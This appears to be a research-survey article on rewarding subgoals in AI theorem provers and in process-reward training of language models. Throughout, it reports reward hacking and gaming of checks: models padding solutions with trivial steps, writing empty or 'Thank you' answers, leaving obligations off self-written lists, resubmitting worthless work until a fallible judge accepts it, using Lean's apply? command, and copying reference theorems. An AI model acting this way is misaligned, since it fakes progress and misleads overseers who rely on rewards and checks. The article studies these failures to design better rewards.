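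The number of training proofs that the theory guarantees is enough grows as a power of the number of decisions. In a family of theorems like this one, that number can therefore be exponentially larger for the flat student as the number of levels increases. The result assumes that successful proofs often contain blocks that can be proved once and reused, and that the student can learn to predict these blocks. The exponential gap also requires the fully written-out proof to be exponentially longer than the one that reuses blocks.

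Sonoda and colleagues compare how many training proofs are enough for each student, but they don't show that either student needs that many. They also note that a flat student might avoid the problem if it recognised all repeated goals as the same.

Their theorem concerns imitation, but the same repetition also affects the value rules. With one step per block, the product rule would give the full tree a value of 0.9²⁰⁴⁷, which is practically zero, and the shared proof a value of 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31.

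### Environments that involve chance

The product rule was derived for theorem proving, where the same tactic in the same state always has the same result. When results are random, multiplying the subgoals' average values can give the wrong answer. Suppose an action leaves two subgoals, both worth 0.9 if a coin lands heads and 0.1 if it lands tails. Each is worth 0.5 on average, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the product is 0.81 with heads and 0.01 with tails, so the true average is 0.41. If heads instead makes the first subgoal worth 0.9 and the second 0.1, and tails swaps them, the averages are still 0.5, but the product is always 0.09. The estimate of 0.25 is then nearly three times the true value.

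The remedy is to multiply the values for each outcome first and then take the average:

V(s) = max over a of { γ Σ P(outcome) ∏ V(s′) },

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes of action a, and the product over the subgoals that each outcome leaves. The equations for branching populations that Etessami and colleagues studied have this form, without the discount. An extra subgoal still can't raise the value, because it adds a factor of at most 1 to every outcome.

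The product also stops reflecting the expected number of steps when that number is random. Suppose a subgoal takes either 1 step or 19, with equal probability. It takes 10 steps on average, but its average discounted value is (0.9 + 0.135)/2 = 0.52, about the same as that of a subgoal that always takes 6 steps. An agent that maximises discounted value would prefer it to a subgoal that always takes 8 steps, worth 0.43, while an agent that minimises the expected number of steps would choose the 8-step subgoal.

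The cost rule works best when outcomes are random, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even if the costs depend on each other. For example, if two independent subgoals each take either 1 or 19 steps with equal probability, each takes 10 steps on average, and the two together take 20. The minimum rule needs the average length of the longer subgoal, which is 14.5 steps, since at least one of them takes 19 steps three times out of four. Applying the rule to the two averages gives only 10.

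### When no proof assistant checks the work

After each tactic, a proof assistant lists the remaining obligations and ensures that proving them is enough to prove the original one. It closes an obligation only when the proof is complete. The rules for combining values depend on both checks.

If the agent writes the list of what remains itself, it can gain by leaving things out. With a full list, the plan for the twelve-step theorem is worth 0.282. If the agent lists only one easy lemma, the plan is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it lists nothing, the plan is worth 0.9, because the empty product is 1. Under the cost rule, an empty list raises the plan's value from −12 to −1. These rules never reward a longer list, so only an outside check makes the agent include everything the task needs.

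A fallible judge of completed subgoals creates a different opening. Suppose the judge accepts worthless work 5 percent of the time, each submission takes one step, and the agent can try again as often as it likes. The value v of submitting worthless work until the judge accepts it satisfies

v = γ(0.05 + 0.95v),

which gives v = 0.31 for γ = 0.9. That is more than the 0.282 for an honest twelve-step proof. The subgoal's value never exceeds 1, and the agent has added no subgoals, so the product rule is working as designed. The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. If the judge always reaches the same verdict on the same work, the agent has to vary its submissions until one gets through.

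Even software for Lean has let false proofs through. Lean's core, the *kernel*, checks complete proofs very reliably, but provers usually work through faster programs built around it. One of these, the Lean REPL, originally did not use the kernel to check the result of each tactic. Because of this gap, the prover that Kripner and colleagues were developing produced 12 incorrect proofs of problems in a standard test set that passed in the REPL's step-by-step mode. The team then checked each newly filled part of a proof after every tactic and verified every finished proof separately in Lean.

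Kripner and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language-model prover, had used the search command `apply?` in its published proofs of two university competition problems. The command helps users find relevant lemmas, and leaving it in a proof makes the proof incomplete. They suggest that the smaller version of the model may have learned to exploit the command, which could explain why it beat the larger version on some kinds of problem. Their tool now bans the command by default.

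A final check removes false proofs from the results, but it may come too late for training. If the faster check determines the agent's reward, the agent learns to repeat whatever that check accepts. AlphaProof checks every tactic during the search as well as the finished proof. To work on one goal at a time, it temporarily closes the others with an axiom that can prove anything. The agent could exploit this axiom if it had access to it, but Hubert and colleagues hid it from normal use, and their final check accepts only proofs that use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

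A proof assistant also can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, AlphaProof's translation system produced a correct formal statement on the first attempt 60 percent of the time, but only 33 percent in combinatorics. For the 2024 competition, experts wrote the formal statements by hand, after the judges indicated that they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve formally stated problems. A faulty translation does less harm in training, because it is still a valid statement for the agent to prove or disprove.

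## Paying for a subgoal by how much it helps

The rules so far stop an agent from gaining extra reward by adding trivial subgoals. A designer may also want to reward the agent for proposing good ones, so that it can learn from attempts where it doesn't complete the main task. This requires measuring how much a subgoal helps.

### A search score that counts proved conjectures

Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Bourbaki*, describe a Lean prover that has no such measure. Its language models write their own intermediate statements, called conjectures, and the prover aims to maximise the expected value of

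Σ γ^t [R(s_t, g₀) + λR(s_t, g_t)].

Here g₀ is the original theorem, g_t is the goal the prover is working on at step t, and R is 1 when a goal is solved and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight given to solving intermediate goals.

A provable but useless conjecture raises this sum. With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, finishing the three-step theorem earns 1 + λ = 1.5, because it is then both the original goal and the current one. A direct proof therefore returns 1.5 × 0.729 = 1.09. If the prover first states and proves 0 = 0, it earns 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 for the conjecture and 1.5 × 0.590 = 0.886 for the delayed theorem, or 1.29 in total. The detour increases the total whenever λ exceeds about 0.21, or about 0.01 for a thirty-step theorem, so the objective violates the no-gain condition.

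The system that Zimmer and colleagues tested follows this objective only loosely. It searches a tree of partial proofs and scores each one by combining its depth with the number of conjectures proved so far. It then extends those with high average scores or few visits. Proving 0 = 0 adds one to the count. Lean checks that each conjecture is well formed and that its proof is correct, but Zimmer and colleagues describe no filter for conjectures that don't help.

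The damage is limited because the score only guides the search and isn't used to train a policy. Trivial conjectures can waste some of the 512 search iterations, but the language models don't become more likely to propose them. Zimmer and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as another way to use their framework, and that would remove this protection.

Bourbaki solved 26 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, which was then a record for models with about 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one of its two component models, had solved 23 with twice as many samples. With 128 samples, adding the search to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 raised the number of problems solved from 15 to 23. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of counting conjectures. Later provers such as LEVER have done much better, and the agent in *LEAP* (2026) formally proved problem A5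 from the 2025 Putnam, one of the hardest problems in its evaluation.

### Comparing success with and without the subgoal

A direct way to measure help is to let a solver attempt the theorem with and without the subgoal, and to pay the difference in its success rate. The solver also has to prove the subgoal, since otherwise the agent could propose the theorem itself and let the solver assume it. The payment is then

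P(subgoal proved) × P(theorem proved, given the subgoal) − P(theorem proved without it).

The table applies this formula to a theorem that the solver proves 10 percent of the time on its own.

| Proposed subgoal | Chance of proving it | Chance of proving the theorem with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The theorem restated | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| A false statement that implies the theorem | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
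| A hard but irrelevant statement | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| A useful lemma | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The formula rewards only the useful lemma. A trivial subgoal gets a reward of exactly zero, so the formula gives the weaker of the two guarantees. A small penalty per subgoal would make that reward negative and give the stronger guarantee.

The designer has to estimate these rates from a limited number of attempts. Suppose the solver proves a theorem half the time, with or without a trivial subgoal, and the designer compares eight attempts with the subgoal to eight without it. In 23 percent of such comparisons, the subgoal will appear to raise the success rate by at least 0.25. If the designer rewards positive differences and ignores negative ones, the useless subgoal receives an average reward of about 0.10. If negative differences are counted too, the average is zero.

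Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, propose a related score for proof ideas written in ordinary language. Their method, Hindsight Hierarchies, starts from theorems with known proofs, on the assumption that it is easier to extract the idea behind a proof than to think of it unaided. For each theorem, it works as follows:

1. A language model reads the theorem and its proof, writes a detailed plan, and condenses the plan into a coarse idea. It does this four times.
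2. The same model tries to prove the theorem with each pair of plan and idea, without seeing the known proof.
3. Each pair receives a score, and the method keeps the best one if its score is at least 0.5.
4. The model trains on the retained pair in three roles: extracting ideas from proofs, predicting them from the theorem alone, and using them to find proofs.

The score is

r + η/ℓ − λ × penalty,

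where r is the share of attempts that succeed and ℓ is the average number of tactics in the successful proofs. If no attempt succeeds, the first two terms are zero. The penalty is the number of characters by which the coarse idea exceeds half the length of the detailed plan. Simon and colleagues suggest η = 1, λ = 0.001 and one attempt per pair. A successful five-tactic proof then contributes 1 + 1/5 = 1.2. If the plan has 400 characters and the coarse idea has 260, the penalty is 60 and the score is 1.14.

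The formula doesn't subtract the solver's success without the idea. Subtracting it would lower the scores of all four ideas for a theorem equally, so the choice among them wouldn't change, but it would affect whether an idea passes the threshold for training. If the solver can prove a theorem unaided, even an empty remark can score well above 0.5, and the model then trains on it. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't show that the idea helped, and that the model might learn to ignore the ideas it receives. Their design already includes an optional proof attempt in which the solver gets no idea. Running it during training too would supply the missing comparison.

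The compression penalty limits the coarse idea only relative to the plan, so the model can avoid the penalty by making the plan longer. A plan that copies out the known proof would probably score well. The model is prompted to write only what someone could plausibly have thought of from the theorem alone, but the score doesn't enforce this. Simon and colleagues have implemented the method but report no experiments yet.

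### When lemmas save attempts

In *Prover Agent*, Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which lemmas reduce the number of attempts a prover needs. They assume that a proof has m parts and that each attempt gets each part right independently with probability p. A direct proof has to get every part right in the same attempt, so it takes 1/p^m attempts on average. If the prover can work on lemmas separately and reuse the proved ones, the number of attempts grows only as 1/p^s, where s is the largest number of parts in any one lemma or in the remainder of the proof.

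For example, with six parts and p = 0.3, a direct proof takes about 1,372 attempts on average. Two lemmas that cover two parts each leave two parts for the final proof, and the three pieces take about 33 attempts in total. If the lemmas cover only one part each, the final proof still has four parts and the total is about 130. Baba and colleagues prove that, for a given set of covered parts, lemmas of equal size are best. A trivial lemma covers none of the parts, so it adds an attempt without reducing the number needed for the final proof.

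Lemmas can also increase the number of attempts needed. With p = 0.9, the direct proof takes 1.9 attempts on average, while proving the three pieces separately takes 3.7. In this example, lemmas reduce the number of attempts only if p is below about 0.76. Baba and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind exists in general. Their agent proposes lemmas only after up to 100 direct attempts have failed. It then makes up to 20 attempts at each of three lemmas and up to 100 more at the theorem. With this budget, it solved 88.1 percent of the problems in MiniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems, and 25 Putnam problems. The agent earns no reward for its lemmas, so it has no incentive to produce them just to collect reward.

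Some of its lemmas are special cases that may never appear in the finished proof. To prove that n² + an is even for every odd a, for instance, the agent might first try a = 1 and a = 3 to see which approach works. A second theorem covers this use. If Z is the right proof strategy and Y is what the prover learns from its lemmas, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is at least

r × exp(−H(Z) + I(Z; Y)),

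where r is the lowest chance of success under any strategy, H(Z) is the prover's initial uncertainty about the strategy, and I(Z; Y) is the amount by which the lemmas reduce it. With eight equally likely strategies and r = 0.5, the bound is 6 percent without lemmas. It rises to 25 percent if the lemmas narrow the choice to two. Proving 0 = 0 rules out no strategy and leaves the bound unchanged. A rule that pays only for lemmas used in the final proof would therefore miss some of the useful ones, whereas comparing success with and without a lemma would count them.

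### Keeping trivial and restated lemmas out

Running the solver twice for every proposed lemma takes a lot of compute, so most systems that reward lemmas use tests that need less. Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024), in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, trained a model to write proofs for Isabelle, another proof assistant. The model may state new lemmas within a proof, and must then prove each one separately. A proved lemma earns a reward of 1 even if the theorem it was meant for remains unproved.

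Two filters run before the model learns from a proof. The first discards the whole example if a lemma directly implies the theorem, for example because it is the same statement. The second removes a lemma if the proof still works without any reference to it, which excludes trivial lemmas such as 0 = 0. The filters don't catch everything. In one example, the model failed to prove that the shortest path from a point to itself has length zero, but it proved a lemma it had proposed along the way, and the system kept that lemma for training. Other lemmas only rephrased existing ones.

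The weights used in training give further protection. A proof of length h that relies on lemmas l₁, …, l_k gets the weight

γ^h ∏ V(l_i),

which is the product rule again, with V as the estimated chance of proving each lemma. If the proof fails even when the lemmas are assumed, its weight is zero. The model therefore learns to prove the lemma from the failed attempt, but it isn't rewarded for having proposed it there.

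With 16 samples per theorem, this training raised the share of test theorems proved from 40.8 to 45.5 percent, compared with 43.4 percent for a model that never proposed lemmas. On newer theorems the two approaches were almost equal, at 39.5 and 39.4 percent. On MiniF2F, proposing lemmas made the results slightly worse. Dong and colleagues suggest that such problems may not need to be split into lemmas.

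Filters matter more when the reward rises with the number of lemmas. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite existing Lean proofs, and one of its objectives was to maximise the number of "effective" subgoals. Heuristics exclude some trivial and duplicate subgoals, but Ahuja and colleagues say debatable ones remain. In one of their examples, the model split a short proof into two lemmas, the first of which merely restated a library theorem for the case at hand.

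An agent can also take more than one step to restate a goal. *LEAP* tested its agent without the language model that reviews its plans. In that test, the agent expanded the definitions in a goal to get a lemma, then folded them back to get a subgoal identical to the original goal. Lean accepted both steps because each was logically valid.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, combine several tests into one reward for a model that proves programs correct in Lean. A decomposition earns nothing unless the lemmas together prove the goal, the proof uses every lemma, and random testing finds no counterexample to any of them. If it passes, its reward is

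max(0, 1 − D/d(G)), with D = T log Σ exp(d(L_i)/T).

Here d is the number of operators in a statement, G is the goal, the L_i are the lemmas and T is a smoothing constant. D is a smooth version of the maximum, so the reward depends mostly on the most complex lemma but still rises when another lemma gets simpler. Li and colleagues chose it because a plain maximum, like the minimum rule described earlier, gives no credit for such partial progress.

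In the paper's example, the goal has 18 operators and the two lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1, D is 8.3 and the reward is 0.54. Adding a trivial lemma increases D slightly, so it lowers the reward, and restating the goal as a lemma gives a reward of zero. The operator count is only a rough guide to difficulty, since some very hard theorems are short. Even so, on one of three test sets, the score ranked a provable case above an unprovable one about 90 percent of the time.

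The trained model proved 62 percent of 427 verification tasks, while the best earlier prover in the comparison proved 24 percent. When Li and colleagues replaced the model's decompositions with GPT-5.2-Pro's on one test set and kept the rest of the system, the success rate fell from 68.7 to 59.2 percent, so the training improved the choice of lemmas. But the model had also learned from examples written by stronger models, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

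### Paying for the right level of difficulty

Another approach rewards one model, the proposer, for tasks that a second model, the solver, can complete only some of the time. Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced an early version, asymmetric self-play, in 2017. One agent carries out a task, and a second agent has to repeat or reverse it. The first agent's reward is proportional to max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A is the time the first agent takes and t_B is the time the second takes. The first agent therefore gets no reward for a task that both can do in one step.

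STP, which Dong and Ma presented in 2025, brought the same idea to theorem proving. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), its proposer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related conjecture. The proposer then trains on conjectures that the prover barely proved. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP relied on a heuristic filter for elegance and that its conjectures tended to cluster around a few topics.

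Later systems for language models often use a simple formula. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − s when s is above zero, and nothing when s is zero. A trivial task has s = 1 and earns nothing, and neither does an impossible one. If the solver makes k independent attempts and succeeds in each with probability p, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^k.

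With eight attempts, the proposer's average reward peaks at 0.65, when p = 0.26. At p = 0.98, it is only 0.02.

But the formula depends only on the success rate. A useful lemma and a pointless puzzle that both have p = 0.26 get the same reward, and the puzzle may be easier to invent. In a long training run on 3,323 Lean problems, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*) found that a proposer rewarded only for difficulty drifted towards long, convoluted statements. Eventually, more than 80 percent of its problems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", far above the share in the original problems.

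Their remedy is to multiply the difficulty reward by a score from a third model, the guide, which rates how relevant each problem is to an unsolved target theorem and how cleanly the problem is stated. With the guide, the share of problems with "or" conclusions stayed close to the share in the original problems. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model could with four attempts at each. The score is still the guide's judgement, not a measurement of how much a problem helps. Bailey and colleagues refined the guide's instructions by repeatedly inspecting the generated problems for flaws, so a new kind of flaw might need new instructions.

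The reward can also measure how much a task helps the solver learn. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes an earlier method, SOAR, that trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks and rewards the proposer for the copy's improvement on reference problems. This requires a separate training run for each group. CompassPlay instead estimates the effect by computing two directions: the one in which training on a task would change the solver's parameters, and the one that would most reduce the solver's error on the reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

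In a coding experiment, average accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher with this reward than with the difficulty reward on programming tests, and 2.7 points higher on mathematics tests. The reward also gave higher accuracy than a reimplementation of SOAR and used less computing time, although SOAR was run only once.

A proposer can also exploit a reward based on measured help. In CompassPlay's Lean experiment, the reference was the proof of a theorem that the proposer could see. By iteration 75, 96 percent of the eligible conjectures were near copies of that theorem, many with only the names changed. Under the difficulty reward, the share of copies had fallen below 1 percent by iteration 40. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much a conjecture's wording differed from the theorem's suppressed the copying. With this correction, CompassPlay needed 40 percent less computing time to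 match the number of theorems that the difficulty reward had reached after 150 iterations.

*G-Zero* (2026) rewards its proposer for questions with hints that change the answer the solver would give unaided, but the changed answer need not be better. The proposer could also gain by writing very long hints, so the method subtracts penalties for length and repetition.

### Paying subgoals out of a fixed budget

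All these schemes create new reward for each good subgoal. Alternatively, the parts of an agent can pay each other, so that new money comes only from the task. Eric Baum built such a system, the Hayek machine, in the late 1990s. In it, many small programs bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, keeps any reward from the environment, and then receives the next winner's bid. New programs replace those that run out of money.

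If the winner at step i pays b_i and earns r_i from the environment, its profit is r_i + b_{i+1} − b_i, where b_{i+1} is what the next winner pays it. Over an episode, the payments between programs cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so programs can't create money by selling to each other, and the total profit is the task reward minus the first bid.

Suppose a program bids 0.8 for the right to take the last step of a task, which earns 1. To act first, a useless program has to outbid it, so it pays more than 0.8. If its action changes nothing, the other program will again bid 0.8, and the useless program sells at a loss. A program that makes the last step easier could sell at a higher price and profit. This works only if the later program's bid reflects the true value of the new state, because a bid that is too high would also reward useless work.

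Baum and Durdanovic tested the approach in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000). Starting from random programs, their economy learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most eight. It learned to unscramble a Rubik's Cube only about halfway.

Because the winner of such an auction pays its own bid, bidders have a reason to bid less than an action is worth to them. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A program's bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Each program does best to bid exactly what the action is worth to it, whatever the others bid, because a higher bid can only add wins that lose money and a lower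 one can only forfeit profitable wins. Economists call such an auction incentive-compatible.

In a sequence of auctions, the value of an action also depends on later bids. Chang and colleagues proved that if every program bids the best return achievable after its own action, no program can gain by changing only its own bid, and the winning actions form an optimal policy. The second-highest bid could be too low to pass the full value back to the previous winner, so they entered two copies of each program, which makes the top two bids equal. The proof doesn't show that programs will reach these bids while still learning. The experiments used small tasks, such as choosing between pre-trained skills in a two-room grid and combining image transformations to make distorted digits recognisable. The designers supplied the actions or skills in these tests, so the results don't show whether auctions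 would prevent farming by an agent that invents its own subgoals.

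## Rewards for the steps of a language model's reasoning

A language model solving a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning before it gives the answer. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning on the answer alone, with a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. To reward partly correct work too, they can add a *process reward model*, a second model that scores each step of the solution. The steps then serve as subgoals, and the model that writes the solution decides where each one begins and ends. The process reward model replaces the proof assistant as the checker, but it can score steps wrongly.

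### Steps that the model can split or join

A process reward model learns from solutions with labelled steps. Human labels are expensive, and PRM800K, the most widely used collection, needed 800,000 of them to cover 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla et al., *ScalePRM*, 2025). *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) labelled steps more cheaply by having a language model complete the solution from each step eight times. A step counted as correct if any of its completions reached the right answer.

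Labels that count a step as correct whenever the solution can still reach the right answer favour trivial steps. Adding the sentence "Next, we find the known numbers" to a partial solution leaves the rest of the task as hard as before, so if the solution could reach the right answer, it still can. The step is therefore labelled correct even though it is needless, and even a scorer that never made a mistake would give it full marks.

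The scoring software finds steps by their formatting. Depending on the study, a new step begins at a blank line, a heading mark or a tag that the model writes. The model can therefore split one calculation into three steps, or join ten steps into one, without changing the mathematics.

Formal proofs have clearer step boundaries because Lean divides a proof into tactics. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use this to reward single tactics without a learned scorer. Every tactic in a finished proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get one fixed score, and everything from the error onwards gets another. But Lean only checks that a tactic is valid, so a step that proves 0 = 0 before the first error in a failed proof gets the same score as a useful one.

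Kim and Yun limit the reward a model can gain from long proofs by crediting each tactic only with its own reward. Adding in the rewards of later tactics had made training unstable. With 64 attempts per problem, their method raised one prover's success rate on MiniF2F from 56.7 to 59.2 percent. On ProofNet, another collection of formal problems, the rate stayed at about 19 percent.

### Adding up the step scores

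Gao and colleagues first tried the obvious reward, the sum of all step scores plus 5 for a correct answer. Each step scored between 0 and 1, so six needless steps with scores near 1 added more reward than a correct answer.

When Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained on mathematics questions, its solutions grew much longer and had many more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored above 0.9. It then wrote steps consisting of an emoji or a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing". These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but because the step scores were added together, the solution earned a return of 146. After one pass through the training questions, accuracy on the MATH benchmark had dropped from 24.9 to 11.2 percent.

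Two common remedies for long answers did not remove the incentive to pad them. Gao and colleagues inserted repeated steps into a correct solution and compared the returns. With a penalty for each step, the padded solution could still get a higher return than the original. Dividing the total score by the number of steps worked better, but a solution could still get a higher return by repeating its last sentence often enough, because adding a step that scores above the average raises the average.

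Their own first remedy, the *clip rule*, turns scores into penalties. If p_k is the score of step k and η is a threshold, the step earns

r_k = min(p_k − η, 0).

With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0, and the step "nothing", which scores 0.13, loses 0.67. No extra step can raise the total, so the clip rule resembles the cost rule in proof search, where no step has a negative cost. It gives only the weaker guarantee, because a needless step that scores above the threshold is not penalised. The clip rule also has to be combined with the reward for a correct answer, because on its own it would favour an empty solution, which has no steps to penalise.

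Their second remedy, the *delta rule*, subtracts the next step's score from each step's own. For a solution with K steps,

- r_k = p_k − p_{k+1} for every step before the second to last,
- r_{K−1} = p_{K−1} for the second to last step,
- r_K = 0 for the last step, which the reward for a correct answer already covers.

From any step k before the last, the rewards add up to

(p_k − p_{k+1}) + (p_{k+1} − p_{k+2}) + … + p_{K−1} = p_k.

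The sum telescopes, as in potential-based shaping, so later steps can't add to the return of earlier ones, however many the model writes. But shaping rewards the rise in potential from one state to the next, while the delta rule subtracts the next step's score from the current one's. The term left over from the start is therefore p₁, the score of the model's own first step, rather than shaping's −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence. With a reward of 5 for a correct answer, an opening step that scores 0.3 higher offsets a 6-percentage-point drop in accuracy.

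A smaller incentive to pad also remains within the solution. Training credits each step with its own score plus the reward for the answer. If a platitude scores 0.97 and a necessary calculation scores 0.70, the platitude gets more credit whenever both lead to the right answer equally often. This extra credit is limited because a score can't exceed 1.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are for the end of training, after five passes through the questions.

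| Reward added to the reward for a correct answer | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.6 |
| One learned score for the whole solution | 30.6 |
| Sum of step scores | 11.2 after one pass |
| Normalised step scores | 29.7 after two passes, 12.4 after five |
| Clip rule | 30.3 |
| Delta rule | 30.7 |
| Clip rule, then delta rule | 31.4 |

Clip and delta prevented the collapse, but they added little to what the model learned from correct answers alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combined rule changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with the outcome reward. The gains were somewhat larger, 0.4 to 1.8 points, when the models sampled each word according to its probability instead of always choosing the most likely one.

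### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Researchers also use process reward models after training, to pick the best of many finished solutions. They usually rank solutions by each one's lowest step score, since one wrong step can spoil the answer. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in training, in a method called PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the lowest score as its return, and the steps after it receive 0. This applies the minimum rule from proof search to a sequence of steps.

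To avoid rewriting the training software, they transform the scores and then add them up as usual. A step with score r_i earns

r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T),

where the sum runs over all steps and T is a *temperature*. The fraction is a weight, and low scores get the largest weights. As T approaches 0, the worst step takes all the weight and the total becomes the exact minimum.

For example, take three steps that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. With T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the worst step has 99.3 percent of the weight and the total is 0.104. Adding a fourth step that scores 0.9 would raise a plain sum from 1.6 to 2.5, but it leaves this total at 0.104. Because the total is a weighted average that only approximates the minimum, adding a hundred such steps would raise it to 0.129, while the exact minimum would stay at 0.1. A lower temperature would narrow this gap,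 but when Cheng and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, they got the best accuracy with 0.1.

With the plain sum, training collapsed by training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. The model had learned to describe a solution without carrying it out. Reasoning steps that explain an approach are rarely wrong and score well, while calculations are sometimes wrong. One model, asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, calculated nothing and instead wrote seven steps of advice, the last of which was to combine the results.

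Training remained stable for much longer with the minimum. The table shows average accuracy on the five tests for the best saved version of each model. In the last column, the model received process rewards on every problem and outcome rewards on a tenth of them.

| Model | Before training | Outcome rewards only | Process rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
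| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Process rewards also reached the same accuracy on one test in about 30 percent of the training steps. The combined reward's lead over outcome rewards is less certain than it looks, because for Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of it comes from one test, AMC23, on which the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. Without that test, the lead shrinks from 5.0 to 0.6 points.

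The minimum did not stop every kind of exploitation. One early variant subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step from each solution's reward, once for every step, so it penalised solutions with more steps even when their total reward was the same. The model learned to avoid blank lines, which separated the steps, and wrote its whole solution as one long step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by spreading the correction over a fixed number of *tokens*, the words and word pieces that a model writes.

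They found no such fix for answers with no steps. In every run with process rewards alone, the model eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. In one run this began at step 270. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it doesn't mark a polite opening as wrong even when no solution follows. Using the minimum step reward encourages omission, because leaving out a difficult step can raise the minimum but never lower it. A prover that wrote its own list of remaining obligations would have the same incentive to leave out difficult ones. Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure in the main experiments.

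Another run, in which Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, collapsed even though it included outcome rewards. None of the correct solutions were highly repetitive until step 361, when a few were, and by step 365 reward and accuracy had collapsed. The answer checker accepted repetitive solutions that reached the right answer, so each one trained the model to repeat more. The minimum doesn't discourage this, since repeating a good step leaves the minimum unchanged. Giving repetitive solutions a reward of 0 hardly helped, because the model began to repeat itself in different words, which the detector missed.

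### Paying for the share of correct steps

Rahman and colleagues built a process reward model without human labels or known answers. They had another model check each solution 16 times and labelled each step correct or incorrect by majority vote. The reward model outputs a judgement of each step with an explanation, then a judgement of the whole solution. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four reward rules.

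One rule pays for the share of correct steps as well as for the verdict. If the scorer marks k of n steps as correct, the reward is

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 or 0. A failed solution with three of its four steps correct earns 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. If the model splits the correct part into nine steps and leaves the mistake as the tenth, it earns 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the same work. With 99 correct steps and one mistake, it earns 0.396. Only a solution without any marked mistakes gains nothing from splitting.

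The training method magnifies the small difference between 0.30 and 0.36. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the software subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by their spread. If all 16 fail, with half earning 0.30 and half 0.36, the adjusted rewards are −1 and +1. They would be the same if half the solutions earned full marks and the other half failed with equal scores. On problems that are too hard for the model, splitting steps can therefore be rewarded as strongly as a correct answer is on other problems.

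During training, the average number of steps rose steadily along with the reward. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a problem about number bases, which the model solved in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, but the later one uses separate steps to state, for example, that 97 in base b is another number in base b. Step inflation thus doesn't necessarily make a solution wrong, but this rule gave the lowest accuracy of the four.

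The table compares the rules by average accuracy on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for school students. The model averaged 29.7 percent before training and 38 percent after training on known answers.

| What earns reward | Accuracy (percent) | What happened without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict alone | 41.1 | The model appended easier problems |
| 40 percent share of correct steps, 60 percent verdict | Lowest of the four | It split steps |
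| The verdict, applied only to steps whose marks agree with it | 44.0 | It kept adding steps |
| 80 percent verdict, 20 percent step marks divided by the number of steps | 41.2 | It put everything into one step |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence for one rule over another.

The rule with the highest accuracy is called Selective Advantage. If a solution scores above its group's average, training makes only the steps marked correct more likely, and if it scores below, training makes only the steps marked incorrect less likely. The rule is meant to avoid penalizing the good steps of a failed solution, but it also leaves a failed solution unpenalized if the scorer marks none of its steps as incorrect. As solutions grew longer, the scorer became less reliable at judging them and marked only a few steps as incorrect, and the number of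 steps kept rising.

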